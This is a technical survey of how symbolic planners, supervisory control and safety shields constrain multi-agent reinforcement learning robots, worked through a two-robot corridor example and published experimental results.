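# Symbolic planners as supervisory constraints on learned multi-agent behaviour

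## How a planner can direct agents that learn

Symbolic planning and reinforcement learning are branches of artificial intelligence that deal with choosing actions over time. A symbolic planner searches an explicit model of facts, actions and their effects for a way to reach a goal. Someone has to write that model by hand, but anyone who can read it can check the plan. A reinforcement learning agent learns how to act by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of it. Today the learned behaviour is usually produced by a deep neural network, which is much harder to interpret than a plan.

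Engineers place a symbolic planner above the learned agents. The planner assigns tasks to the agents and sets their order, and the learned networks control movement. This is attractive for teams of robots because people can prove properties of a plan, such as that it never sends two robots into the same corridor at once. But a plan only partly specifies what the robots do, and the central question is how much of the proof still holds when deep networks carry out the plan.

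### Agents that learn together

The usual model for a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to a probability for each action. The agent has no access to the probabilities or the reward function and must find a good policy by acting. Q-learning, the method behind many of the early systems, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each move it corrects the estimate:

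Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. In its simplest form, Q-learning stores these estimates in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which also produces values for states the agent has never visited.

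A Markov game extends the model to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and reward, and the environment responds to the joint action, which is the combination of actions that all agents take at one moment. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains agents in such a game by trial, error and reward. *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists three standard difficulties with MARL. First, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have almost ten million. Second, training needs a great deal of data. Third, the environment is non-stationary from any one agent's point of view because the other agents are also learning. The same action in the same state can therefore turn out well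 early in training and badly later.

Interaction also produces emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody specified for any one agent. For example, two robots that have each learned to step aside for an approaching robot may step aside for each other indefinitely, a fault that testing either robot alone would not reveal.

### What a plan contains

A planning state is a set of facts that are true, with every other fact taken to be false. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, define an action by four sets of facts: those that must be true before it starts (pre⁺), those that must be false (pre⁻), those it makes true (eff⁺) and those it makes false (eff⁻). Applying an action in a state S where its preconditions hold gives the new state

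S′ = (S \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

that is, remove the facts the action makes false and add those it makes true. There is exactly one result, with no room for chance. A plan is a collection of such actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal facts hold.

A total-order plan puts its steps in a single sequence. A partial-order plan fixes only part of the order, and every sequence that satisfies its constraints must reach the goal. In an office example from Illanes and colleagues, a robot has to deliver coffee and mail. It must get each item before delivering it, but the order is otherwise free. Six sequences of the four steps satisfy these two constraints, and the robot can learn which is shortest from its current position.

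Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from tasks instead of goal facts. The modeller supplies methods, each of which specifies a task, the conditions under which the method applies, and smaller tasks that accomplish it. *HATP* (Lallement, de Silva and Alami, 2014) describes a planner that takes an abstract task, picks a method whose conditions hold, replaces the task with the method's subtasks, and repeats this until only primitive steps remain. If the planner reaches a task that no method fits, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another. The taxi problem in *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues) needs only two methods. The first applies when a passenger is in the taxi, and it drops that passenger and then transports the rest. The second applies when a passenger is not yet at the destination, and it picks that passenger up and then continues the transport task. For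 one passenger, the planner produces the plan "pickup, drop".

Hand-written methods speed up HATP's search for an optimal plan but limit it to plans those methods can generate. HATP treats agents as a separate kind of object, which helps when planning for teams. Every action specifies the agent responsible for it. Once HATP has a complete plan, it splits the plan into one stream per agent and adds causal links between the streams, so that an agent waits until another agent's action has made a required fact true.

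### Two robots and one corridor

Suppose robots A and B must use a corridor six cells long and one cell wide, with a room at each end. A starts in the west room and has to get to the east room; B has to make the opposite trip. They cannot pass each other inside. The planner orders "A crosses, then B crosses", and the two plan steps look like this:

| Plan step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
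| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A crosses | A in west room; no robot in corridor | A in east room | A in west room |
| B crosses | B in east room; A in east room; no robot in corridor | B in west room | B in east room |

The precondition "A in east room" on B's step forces that step to come after A's. Without it, neither step would supply anything the other needs, so a planner could leave the two unordered, and either order would be valid. But a partial-order plan that permits either order does not by itself permit both steps at once. A careless split into two streams would lose that distinction, and each robot would find the corridor empty and enter.

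Even with the ordering in place, the plan steps leave most of the crossing unspecified. They set no limit on speed, so A may cross in seven moves or stand in cell 3 for an hour. They also don't specify where B waits. "B in east room" is true wherever B stands in that room, including the cell at the mouth of the corridor. If B waits there, A will get as far as cell 6 and be unable to leave. The team is then stuck, even though the plan is valid and every precondition held when A set off. If someone leaves a box in cell 4, the plan step allows A to push it, wait, or back out into the west room.

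The model also describes the world only before and after each crossing, not during it. Illanes and colleagues credit Ryan's 2002 system as the first of this general type, and report that Ryan required an action's preconditions to hold for as long as the action ran. "A crosses" would break that rule on its first move, because A itself would then be a robot in the corridor.

*PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same looseness with a symbolic plan for opening a door, which contains the steps "activate" and "push". To activate the door, the agent has to grip the knob with suitable force and turn it clockwise. To push the door, it has to use enough force to open it without damage. The symbolic model includes neither the forces nor the turning direction, so the agent has to learn them by trial and error.

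### From cells to facts

The planner's model is an abstraction, a simplified version of the environment with far fewer states. If each room in the corridor example has four cells, there are 14 cells and 14 × 13 = 182 ways to place the two robots. The facts in the table record only whether each robot is in the west room, the corridor or the east room, which gives nine combinations. Adding speed, heading and battery charge would multiply the 182 but leave the nine unchanged. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, by Grzes and Kudenko, uses a maze of 13 by 18 cells where an agent collects six flags, so there are up to 14,976 low-level states. The planner tracks only which area the agent is in and which flags it holds, which gives 448 states.

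This compression makes planning practical. Kokel and colleagues compare it to driving. A route planner works with places and motorway exits, while the driver deals with other cars, whose positions nobody could have known when planning the route. The drawback is that one abstract state covers situations whose differences can matter, such as B being in the far corner of the room and B being in the doorway.

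A labelling function connects the two levels by mapping a real or simulated state to the set of symbolic facts held to be true in it. In systems that train one policy per plan step, its output also determines when a step is over. Illanes and colleagues end a step as soon as the labelled facts meet a stated condition, which can be weaker than the step's full effects. Their condition for ending the coffee delivery step requires only that the robot be at the office, so that the same learned policy can also be used to deliver mail.

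An error in the labelling function therefore causes an error in carrying out the plan. If it returns "A in east room" when A's front wheels cross the line, B may start while the back of A is still in cell 6. In a simulator the programmer can usually compute the labels exactly, but on a real robot they come from sensors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) observes that much of the work on inferring task structure from experience assumes noise-free detectors, which are hard to obtain in practice.

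### Three ways to bind a learner to a plan

In the literature, a planner directs learning agents in three ways: it chooses which policy runs, rewards agents for following the plan, or removes some of the actions available to them. Many systems combine these methods.

When the planner chooses the policy, each plan step has a low-level policy trained to achieve it, and the system runs these policies in plan order. Researchers usually implement them as options, which are policies with a stopping condition. Illanes and colleagues automatically generate an option from each step and train it with a reward for making the step's target facts true. In the corridor, A's crossing policy would run until the labelling function returned "A in east room", and then B's would run. The agent can still reach the target by any route and at any speed.

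Grzes and Kudenko bind the learner through reward instead. They rely on a theorem by Ng and colleagues about bonuses of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives every state a number, its potential. Adding such a bonus to the ordinary reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Grzes and Kudenko let Φ rise by one with each completed plan step. In the corridor, Φ would be 0 at the start, 1 once A is across and 2 once both are. With γ = 0.99, completing A's crossing earns a bonus of 0.99, and undoing it costs 1. For states that do not occur in the plan they considered a potential of zero, and rejected it because an agent with a faulty plan could then get stuck, penalised for every move away from it. Their algorithm gives such states the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. The agent remains free to take any action and to abandon the plan when something else pays better.

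That freedom is deliberate, but it is a problem if the plan is meant to act as a constraint. Suppose one learner controls both robots, and the best policy under its ordinary reward sends B in first. Because the plan's bonus preserves the optimal policy, the best policy with the bonus also sends B in first. Here the plan speeds up learning but does not constrain the fully trained policy. Reward machines, which are automata that give reward when the right facts occur in the right order, can make the order part of the task itself.

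Removing actions is the most direct method. *A synthesis of automated planning and reinforcement learning for efficient, robust decision-making* (Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone, 2016) presents DARLING, in which a planner rules out clearly poor courses of action and the agent learns among the rest. On a service robot in an office building, planning alone often failed and learning alone often took too long to complete the tasks. DARLING quickly learned to carry out all of them, even when it started from the same model that planning alone had failed with. A shield also removes actions, but it blocks those that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. With either method, the agent can still choose any remaining action, including standing still if that is allowed.

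*Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, is the one direct comparison of these arrangements. It is a small study of a single agent in two grid worlds, with policies for the individual steps already partly trained. Running those policies in the strict order of one plan gave fair results almost at once and then stopped improving. Learners that could pick any of the policies, and were rewarded only for completing the plan, needed up to ten times as much training to reach a similar level. A learner that could pick only policies advancing some ordering of a partial-order plan did best throughout. The study measured reward, so it ranks the arrangements by how well they help an agent learn a task, not by safety.

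### "Never" and "eventually"

Claims that a plan makes a team behave well involve two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something never happens, such as A and B being in the corridor together. A progress property requires that something eventually happens, such as both robots getting across. They need separate treatment because a team can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. B waiting in the doorway violates progress but not safety, whereas the labelling error that sends B in too early violates safety.

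Each property can also be about the plan or about the resulting behaviour. The safety claim about the corridor plan is trivially true, because the model jumps from before each crossing to after it, so no state in the plan has even one robot in the corridor. But people care about whether the robots stay apart during the crossings. That depends on what B does while A is crossing, and the plan gives B no step for that period.

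It also matters whether the system forbids an action outright or only penalises it. In the office world of Illanes and colleagues, the robot should not enter certain cells, but the penalty for entering one is 10, compared with 1 for an ordinary move. An agent that has correctly learned to minimise its total penalty will therefore walk through a forbidden cell whenever avoiding it would take more than nine extra moves.

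The same paper contains a theorem about progress that links plans to behaviour. Illanes and colleagues call a symbolic model consistent with an environment if every optimal policy for a plan step finishes with probability 1 and changes the facts exactly as the step's effects prescribe. Suppose the model is consistent, and the reward function gives either a penalty for every move or a single reward at the goal. Then, if a valid plan exists from the starting state, the best policy that the hierarchy permits reaches the goal with probability 1. This result holds for optimal policies, but a deep network trained for a fixed time may not learn one. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens on the way to the goal.

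Consistency is a strong requirement even with one agent. The paper's second test world, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, does not meet this requirement. An agent carrying wood that walks over a tool bench turns the wood into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else, and the symbolic model omits this side effect. In this world, the learner that followed a partial-order plan did no better than a hierarchical learner without a plan. A monitor added later works backwards from the goal to compute which facts the rest of the plan still needs, and picks the next step accordingly. It improved the results considerably, but they still did not reach high quality.

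A second robot makes the demand harder to meet. If B is parked in the doorway, no policy for A can complete "A crosses", however well A has learned, so the model is inconsistent even though the table describes A's own trip correctly. Whether A's step works now depends on B's policy. The model lacks what planning researchers call downward refinement, the property that every valid abstract plan can be turned into a valid sequence of primitive actions. Kokel and colleagues use a planner that assumes each step's outcome is certain, while their learner deals with outcomes that depend on chance. They claim optimality only for the policies that carry out individual steps, under conditions on the abstraction, and not for the combined behaviour.

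### From one learner to a team

Researchers first put a symbolic planner above a reinforcement learner over twenty years ago. PLANQ, by Grounds and Kudenko, followed Ryan's system. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning* (Yamamoto, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2018) describes PLANQ as using a planner to define the high-level behaviour and a separate Q-learner for each high-level action to learn how to perform that action in a grid world. In PEORL, Yang and colleagues fed the average reward learned for each step back into the planner, which then searched for a better plan until it could find none. Illanes and colleagues let users state a task as a set of goal facts, and measured how much training the plan saved. On the last of four office tasks, their partial-order method settled within about ten moves of the optimum after 70,000 training steps. A hierarchical learner without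 a plan needed at least 1.8 million steps for a comparable result, and plain Q-learning, which did reach the optimum, needed 3.85 million. RePReL added relations between objects and gave each step's learner only the facts relevant to that step, so that a policy for picking up one passenger ignores where the others are.

Early systems such as PEORL and the plans-as-instructions work of Illanes and colleagues used tabular learners. The survey by Yu and colleagues traces the move to deep networks through PEORL's successor, SDRL, and *Deep RePReL*, by Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues. All of these systems direct a single agent. HATP was already splitting plans among several agents in 2014, but it did not direct learned policies. Neary and colleagues later used reward machines to divide a team's task among learners, and in 2025 Prabhakar and colleagues extended RePReL to teams in MaRePReL, whose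 planner also assigns each step to an agent. RePReL's planner could treat everything outside its agent as a fixed environment, but in a team, part of that environment is another policy that is still changing.

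## Proofs for a central filter on joint actions

A central filter receives the joint action that the agents' networks output, checks it against a model and a safety rule, and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. The proof of safety does not depend on what the policies have learned, so the guarantee still holds as they change. The theory behind these filters comes from control engineering and is more than twenty years older than deep reinforcement learning.

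### Supervisory control

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe the system under control, which they call the plant, as a generator of events such as "task completed" or "machine breaks down". Their basic model includes the order of events but not their timing. One run of the plant is a string of events, and L is the set of all strings the plant can produce.

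A supervisor can disable controllable events but not uncontrollable ones. It observes the sequence of events so far and chooses which controllable events to disable next, but it cannot force an event to happen. A planner above a learned policy is in much the same position. It can keep robot A out of the corridor, but once A is inside, A's network determines when it comes out.

Let K be the set of strings that an engineer wants to permit, including every initial part of each string. K is controllable if the following holds for every string s in K and every uncontrollable event u:

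if su is in L, then su is in K

In other words, no uncontrollable event can take the plant from a permitted string to a forbidden one. Suppose B is parked in the doorway at the east end, and the rule forbids A from coming out into an occupied doorway. The string "A enters" breaks no rule, but the plant can follow it with "A comes out", which breaks the rule and which the supervisor cannot disable. The supervisor therefore has to keep A out of the corridor until B has moved, and keep B out of the doorway while A is inside.

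If K is not controllable, the engineer wants the largest part of it that is. There is only one such part, because the union of controllable sets is also controllable. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding this largest set. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (Wonham and Ramadge) gave a way to compute it. The computation starts with all the legal strings, removes those that an uncontrollable event could turn into a violation, and repeats until there are none left to remove. If finite automata can describe the plant and the rule, the computation ends after finitely many rounds. The result defines the least restrictive supervisor, because a supervisor that permitted any more could not always prevent a violation.

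In Ramadge and Wonham's survey, a plant is nonblocking if every string it produces can be extended to one that completes a task. This rules out dead ends but does not guarantee that the plant will ever complete a task.

According to the survey, the basic algorithms take time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of processes. In one of its examples, two users share a single resource, and each is idle, requesting it or using it, which gives nine joint states. With ten users there would be 59,049.

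### From a rule to a shield

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a similar component, called a shield, to a reactive system such as a hardware design. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to a single learning agent, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended it to joint actions.

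A shield resembles a planner that returns every safe action instead of one plan. For each state in the model, the shield's algorithm computes which actions leave the team able to stay safe forever. The learned policies then choose among those actions.

In one example, robots A and B are in the corridor, away from its ends, with A west of B. Each can stay or move one cell west or east, so there are nine joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate their method with nearly the same case, two agents in a row of six cells.

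The engineer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences. Let d be B's cell number minus A's, so that d = 1 means the robots are in adjacent cells. With A's action given first and □ meaning "always", the rule is

□ ¬( d = 0, or d = 1 and the joint action is (stay, west), (east, west) or (east, stay) )

The three listed joint actions are those in which one robot drives into the other or the two try to swap places. Software translates the formula into a finite automaton that reads observations and actions one at a time. Here the automaton needs only two states, "intact" and "violated", and it never leaves "violated" once it enters. The translation works for any safety rule in LTL, because every violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of moves.

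The engineer also supplies the abstraction as an automaton. For this rule it only has to track the distance:

d′ = d + m(B) − m(A)

where m is 1 for a move east, 0 for staying and −1 for a move west. It contains nothing about destinations, rewards or battery charge. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that a model too coarse for planning can still be good enough for a shield. For a team of rescue robots, they suggest, low-resolution satellite images might do.

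The algorithm then combines the two automata into a product, whose states pair a distance with the status of the rule. It treats the product as a game. On each turn the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the team picks a joint action. The team wins if the rule is never broken. To find the states from which the team can win, the algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states in which the rule is intact, and computes

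W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = the states in Wₖ where, for every possible observation, some joint action leads to a state in Wₖ

until the set stops shrinking. What remains is the winning region W. The method is the same repeated removal that Wonham and Ramadge used on strings. A joint action is safe if it leads to a state in W. For robots in adjacent cells the result is:

| | B moves west | B stays | B moves east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
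| A moves west | safe | safe | safe |
| A stays | blocked | safe | safe |
| A moves east | blocked | blocked | safe |

When the robots are adjacent, six of the nine joint actions are safe. With one empty cell between them, eight are safe, and the exception is (east, west), which would put both robots in that cell. The rule does not list this action, but the algorithm finds it because it leads to d = 0. With two or more empty cells between the robots, all nine are safe.

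The algorithm has to look further ahead when robots cannot stop at once. Suppose a moving robot rolls one more cell after the order to stop. Two robots rolling towards each other with at most one empty cell between them will then collide whatever their orders, so the algorithm removes those states. The shield now lets two stationary robots set off towards each other only if there are at least four empty cells between them, instead of two. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank. Its inlet valve admits up to two litres a second and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their product game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

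### Replacing an unsafe joint action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner replaces any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. The second placement also works for a policy already trained without a shield.

They prove that a shield of either kind interferes as little as its model allows. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a risk of violation that no later behaviour can remove. Only a more precise abstraction could justify allowing the action.

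ElSayed-Aly and colleagues place their shield after the learners and also require each correction to change as few agents' actions as possible. When the shield changes an agent's action, that agent receives a penalty so that it can learn to avoid unsafe choices.

In the corridor, this requirement makes the shield turn one robot back instead of stopping both. Suppose the robots are in adjacent cells and choose (east, west). Stopping both would change two actions, but turning either robot round changes only one, because (west, west) and (east, east) are both safe. The safety rule does not determine which robot turns back. If the shield always turns A back, the team stays safe, but B will continue through the corridor even when the plan is for A to cross first.

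The engineer can prevent this by adding the plan's order to the rule, so that B must stay out of the corridor until A is in the east room. LTL has a version of "until" that does not require A ever to arrive, which makes this a safety rule. The shield then blocks B at the doorway, so the robots never meet inside. A shield can therefore enforce a plan's order on networks that were never trained to follow it.

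### Why the proof covers an untrained network

The proof is by induction. The team starts in a state in W. From every state in W, at least one joint action leads to another state in W, and the shield allows only such actions. So the team is still in W after any number of moves, and the rule holds in every state in W.

The proof does not depend on the networks' weights, so the safety guarantee holds for a trained network, one halfway through training, or one with random weights. It also holds while each robot's partner is still learning. Two policies that are harmless alone cannot combine to cause a collision, because the shield checks the robots' actions together. But the proof has four premises, all about the world outside the networks.

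The abstraction has to allow for everything the real system can do that bears on the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the abstraction as a win for the shield, so they prove that the rule can be broken only after the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. Suppose someone has left a box behind A. The abstraction predicts that (west, west) will keep the robots one cell apart, but the box stops A, and B drives into A. The engineer could guard against this by assuming that any move may fail, but then (west, west) and (east, east) become unsafe too, and two robots in adjacent cells have four safe joint actions instead of six. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, warn that coarse abstractions can make a shield so restrictive that the agent cannot explore properly or find its best policy.

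The labels also have to be correct. If a sensor reports one empty cell between robots that are adjacent, the shield will let A drive into B. The third premise is that the team starts in the winning region, because no filter can prevent a collision between two robots that are already moving towards each other at close range when it is switched on.

Finally, the shield must receive every agent's state and chosen action before any action takes effect, and must be able to override each agent. A cart with a human driver doesn't meet this condition, so it belongs to the environment, and the game has to treat the driver's actions as uncontrollable events and allow for any of them. If the cart can always catch a robot, the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

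The guarantee also holds only while the shield is active. An agent that receives penalties for unsafe choices during training may still make some afterwards. If it instead receives the reward for the substituted action, it has no reason to avoid unsafe choices.

### What happened on four maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say their work is, to their knowledge, the first to give MARL a safety guarantee. Their main tests used four grid maps, each with two agents that had to move from a start cell to a target cell. An agent earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 for each valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. Each of ten independent runs had 1,000 training episodes followed by ten evaluation episodes, in which 5% of the agents' moves were still exploratory.

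Without a shield they tested independent Q-learning, where each agent ignores the other, and CQ-learning, where an agent takes the other into account only in situations that have led to conflict. They then added shields to CQ-learning, either one central shield or several "factored" shields that each cover part of the map. These are the average results:

| Map | Collisions, independent Q-learning | Collisions, CQ-learning | Collisions, either shield | Reward, CQ-learning | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
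| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 20.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 72.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The collision figures are probably totals over a run's ten evaluation episodes, since one of them, 72.6, is more than double the average SUNY episode length of 34.8 steps.

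The zero collision counts follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software was built correctly. The rewards are more informative because no theorem covers them. The central shield raised the reward of CQ-learning on three maps and barely lowered it on the fourth. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions may make learning more stable. On the MIT map, though, independent Q-learning also had no collisions and earned 77.33, slightly more than CQ-learning with the central shield.

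ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, raising the penalty for collisions. With independent Q-learning, higher penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the agents took more steps to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some agents stopped pursuing their targets. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly at a fairly low penalty, but they were still not guaranteed to reach zero.

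There are two reasons to expect this. First, an agent has to collide, or at least risk colliding, to learn the penalty for a collision. Second, if it still has a 10% chance of colliding on its way to a target worth 100, a penalty of 1,000 cancels the expected gain, and staying away becomes the better policy. A shield removes the colliding moves without changing the target's value.

### More than two robots

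The central shield worked for two agents, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report that they failed to synthesise one for more than two on the grid maps. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with each added agent. In the corridor example, two robots have 182 possible placements with nine joint actions in each, which makes 1,638 combinations. Three robots have 58,968, and four have almost two million. Könighofer and colleagues avoid checking everything in advance by computing safety at run time for the states that could soon occur. But their shield controls only one agent, among others that move at random, and it blocks actions based on their probability of causing a violation.

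ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also propose factored shields to address this limit. They divide the map into regions and synthesise a shield for each, with a maximum number of agents it can handle at once. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. Unless both shields allow it, the agent performs a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

Suppose a western shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the corridor and an eastern shield covers cells 4 to 6. If A is staying in cell 3 and B tries to move there from cell 4, the western shield blocks the move and B stays in cell 4. The eastern shield has to allow for this, so it cannot let a third robot enter cell 4 until B has left. A central shield can let robots follow each other closely anywhere in the corridor, but factored shields force a gap at the border. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention delays from switching shields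 as one reason factored shields sometimes produce worse policies. The largest difference was on the MIT map, where the reward fell from 73.94 to 37.96.

The safety proof still holds, provided the default action is always safe. Robots that need an extra cell to stop would need a different default or wider margins at the borders. The researchers also had to draw the regions by hand, using 3 × 3 blocks on the grid maps. The procedure still collects every agent's action and can override all of them, so it remains a central filter, though built in pieces. Splitting a shield among the agents themselves requires a different proof.

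Factored shields made it possible to test deep networks on a larger team. Four agents learned two navigation tasks, "cross" and "antipodal", using MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent models of the others' policies during training. Without shields, the agents averaged 207 collisions in the cross task over 20,000 training episodes and 14,419 in the antipodal task. With factored shields, they had none in either task, even before the networks had learned anything.

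Rewards in the cross task were about the same with and without shields, but in the antipodal task the unshielded agents earned more. The penalty for a collision was only 1 in these tasks, so agents had little incentive to avoid one if colliding got them to their targets sooner. In that case, avoiding collisions lowers the reward, and a comparison of rewards alone would favour the team that collides.

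### Safe but stuck

If both robots stop face to face in the corridor and wait forever, the shield never intervenes, because (stay, stay) is safe in every position. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield cannot deadlock, but this means only that it always allows at least one action, which may be to wait. The shielded agents did reach their targets on the four grid maps, but because of what they had learned.

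The shield cannot enforce "both robots eventually get across" in the same way. However long the robots have waited, they could still cross later, so no finite wait breaks the rule. An engineer can turn the goal into a safety rule by adding a deadline, such as requiring A to cross within 40 moves. The shield would then block waiting once A had no time to spare. But the automaton would have to count moves, which makes the game much larger, and the abstraction would have to guarantee that A's moves succeed. If the engineer has assumed that any move may fail, as a precaution against collisions, no shield can guarantee the deadline.

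In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include conditions on the starting state, rules that always hold, and goals that must be met again and again. The restriction keeps synthesis polynomial, whereas synthesis for full LTL is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

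The winning region of a GR(1) game contains only states from which the system can still meet its goals. Suppose the robots cannot reverse inside the corridor. An ordinary collision shield would let both enter from opposite ends, since they can always stop before they touch, but then neither could get out. If the specification requires each robot to complete its crossings, a GR(1) shield blocks the second robot from entering. It still lets A stand in cell 3 indefinitely, since A could cross later. Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield keeps such goals achievable without enforcing them. This is essentially the nonblocking property from supervisory control, applied to recurring goals.

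Their main concern is what to do when an assumption turns out to be false. One of their test cases is a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

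In their system, a monitor checks the assumptions at every step and pauses the agent when one fails. A program that learns logical rules from examples then weakens the assumptions just enough to allow what has happened. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses it to decide how to weaken the guarantees. For the mine pump, the repaired specification requires pumping only when water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification can be met, that it is consistent with the events that triggered the repair, and that the system can continue from its current state.

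The proof covers a weaker guarantee for the repaired shield, which permits the mine to flood while methane is present. The original shield did not. The choice to weaken this guarantee rests on the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood. Agents with the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees in every evaluation episode over ten training runs. Agents with fixed shields met them in no episodes, and two methods that teach safety during training met them in about 1%. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also met them in every episode, but its average reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the agents with the adaptive shield.

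The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. Partway through each dive, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as expected. Fixed shields based on the wrong rate almost always failed, while the adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied in every episode. The repair achieved this by dropping two of the goals to reach divers. The reported success rate covers only the oxygen rule, because a shield cannot enforce the rescues.

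Assumptions about progress are harder to monitor than assumptions about safety. When Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water must always eventually clear, the specification became impossible to meet, because methane might never disperse. They had to assume that there would always eventually be two methane-free steps in a row. No finite observation can refute that assumption, so after a long wait the monitor can only issue a warning. A corridor shield would similarly have to assume that a robot which keeps trying to move will eventually succeed. Georgescu and colleagues used a single agent in both of their experiments, and they describe extending the method to teams as a longer-term goal.

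## Proofs for agents that act without a central filter

A central filter must receive every robot's chosen action before any robot moves, which requires fast and reliable communication. Without a central filter, each robot must use what it observes to work out its own mask, the set of actions it is allowed to take. Because no robot knows what the others are about to do, the safety proof has to cover every combination of actions that the masks allow. This rules out some safe behaviour, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose which safe behaviour to exclude.

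### What separate masks leave out

Take robots A and B in adjacent corridor cells again, with A west of B. The central shield allows six of the nine joint actions. If each robot has its own mask, the allowed joint actions are all the pairings of an action from A's mask with one from B's, and every pairing has to be safe. The following count is a calculation from the corridor example, not a published result. It lists every choice of masks that cannot be enlarged:

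| A's mask | B's mask | Joint actions allowed | Convoy moves allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| west | west, stay, east | 3 | both west |
| west, stay | stay, east | 4 | none |
| west, stay, east | east | 3 | both east |

So independent masks can keep at most four of the six safe joint actions. The two they lose are (west, west) and (east, east), in which the robots travel in convoy. Masks that allowed both would also let A drive east while B drives west, which is unsafe. The robots can still travel in convoy with two empty cells between them, because all nine joint actions are safe at that distance.

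A more cautious rule allows each robot only the actions that are safe whatever the other does. When the robots are adjacent, A can only move west and B can only move east, which leaves one joint action out of six.

### Dividing a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives a procedure that turns any central shield into one local shield per agent. For each situation, the procedure picks one joint action that the central shield allows and gives each agent its part of it. It then goes through the agents' other actions one at a time, accepting an action only if it is safe in every combination with the actions the other agents may already take.

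Suppose the procedure starts from (stay, stay) in the corridor. It can add "west" to A's mask, because (west, stay) is safe, but not "east". It can't add "west" to B's mask, because (stay, west) is unsafe, even though (west, west) is safe. It can add "east" to B's mask, which gives the four-action choice in the table. If it starts from (east, east) instead, the final masks let A follow B eastwards. Melcer and colleagues leave the starting action and the order arbitrary, so whether the team can travel in convoy depends on those choices, even with the same central shield. They compare the outcome to a right of way, where one agent has to accommodate whatever the other may do.

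Each agent must also know which mask applies. This depends on the central shield's internal state, which may depend on what every agent did. In an example from the paper, several agents each control a valve and see only the flow of water. When no water flows through another agent's valve, an agent can't tell whether that valve is closed or is open with no flow by chance. The procedure therefore also rejects any action that would leave an agent unsure of the shield's next state.

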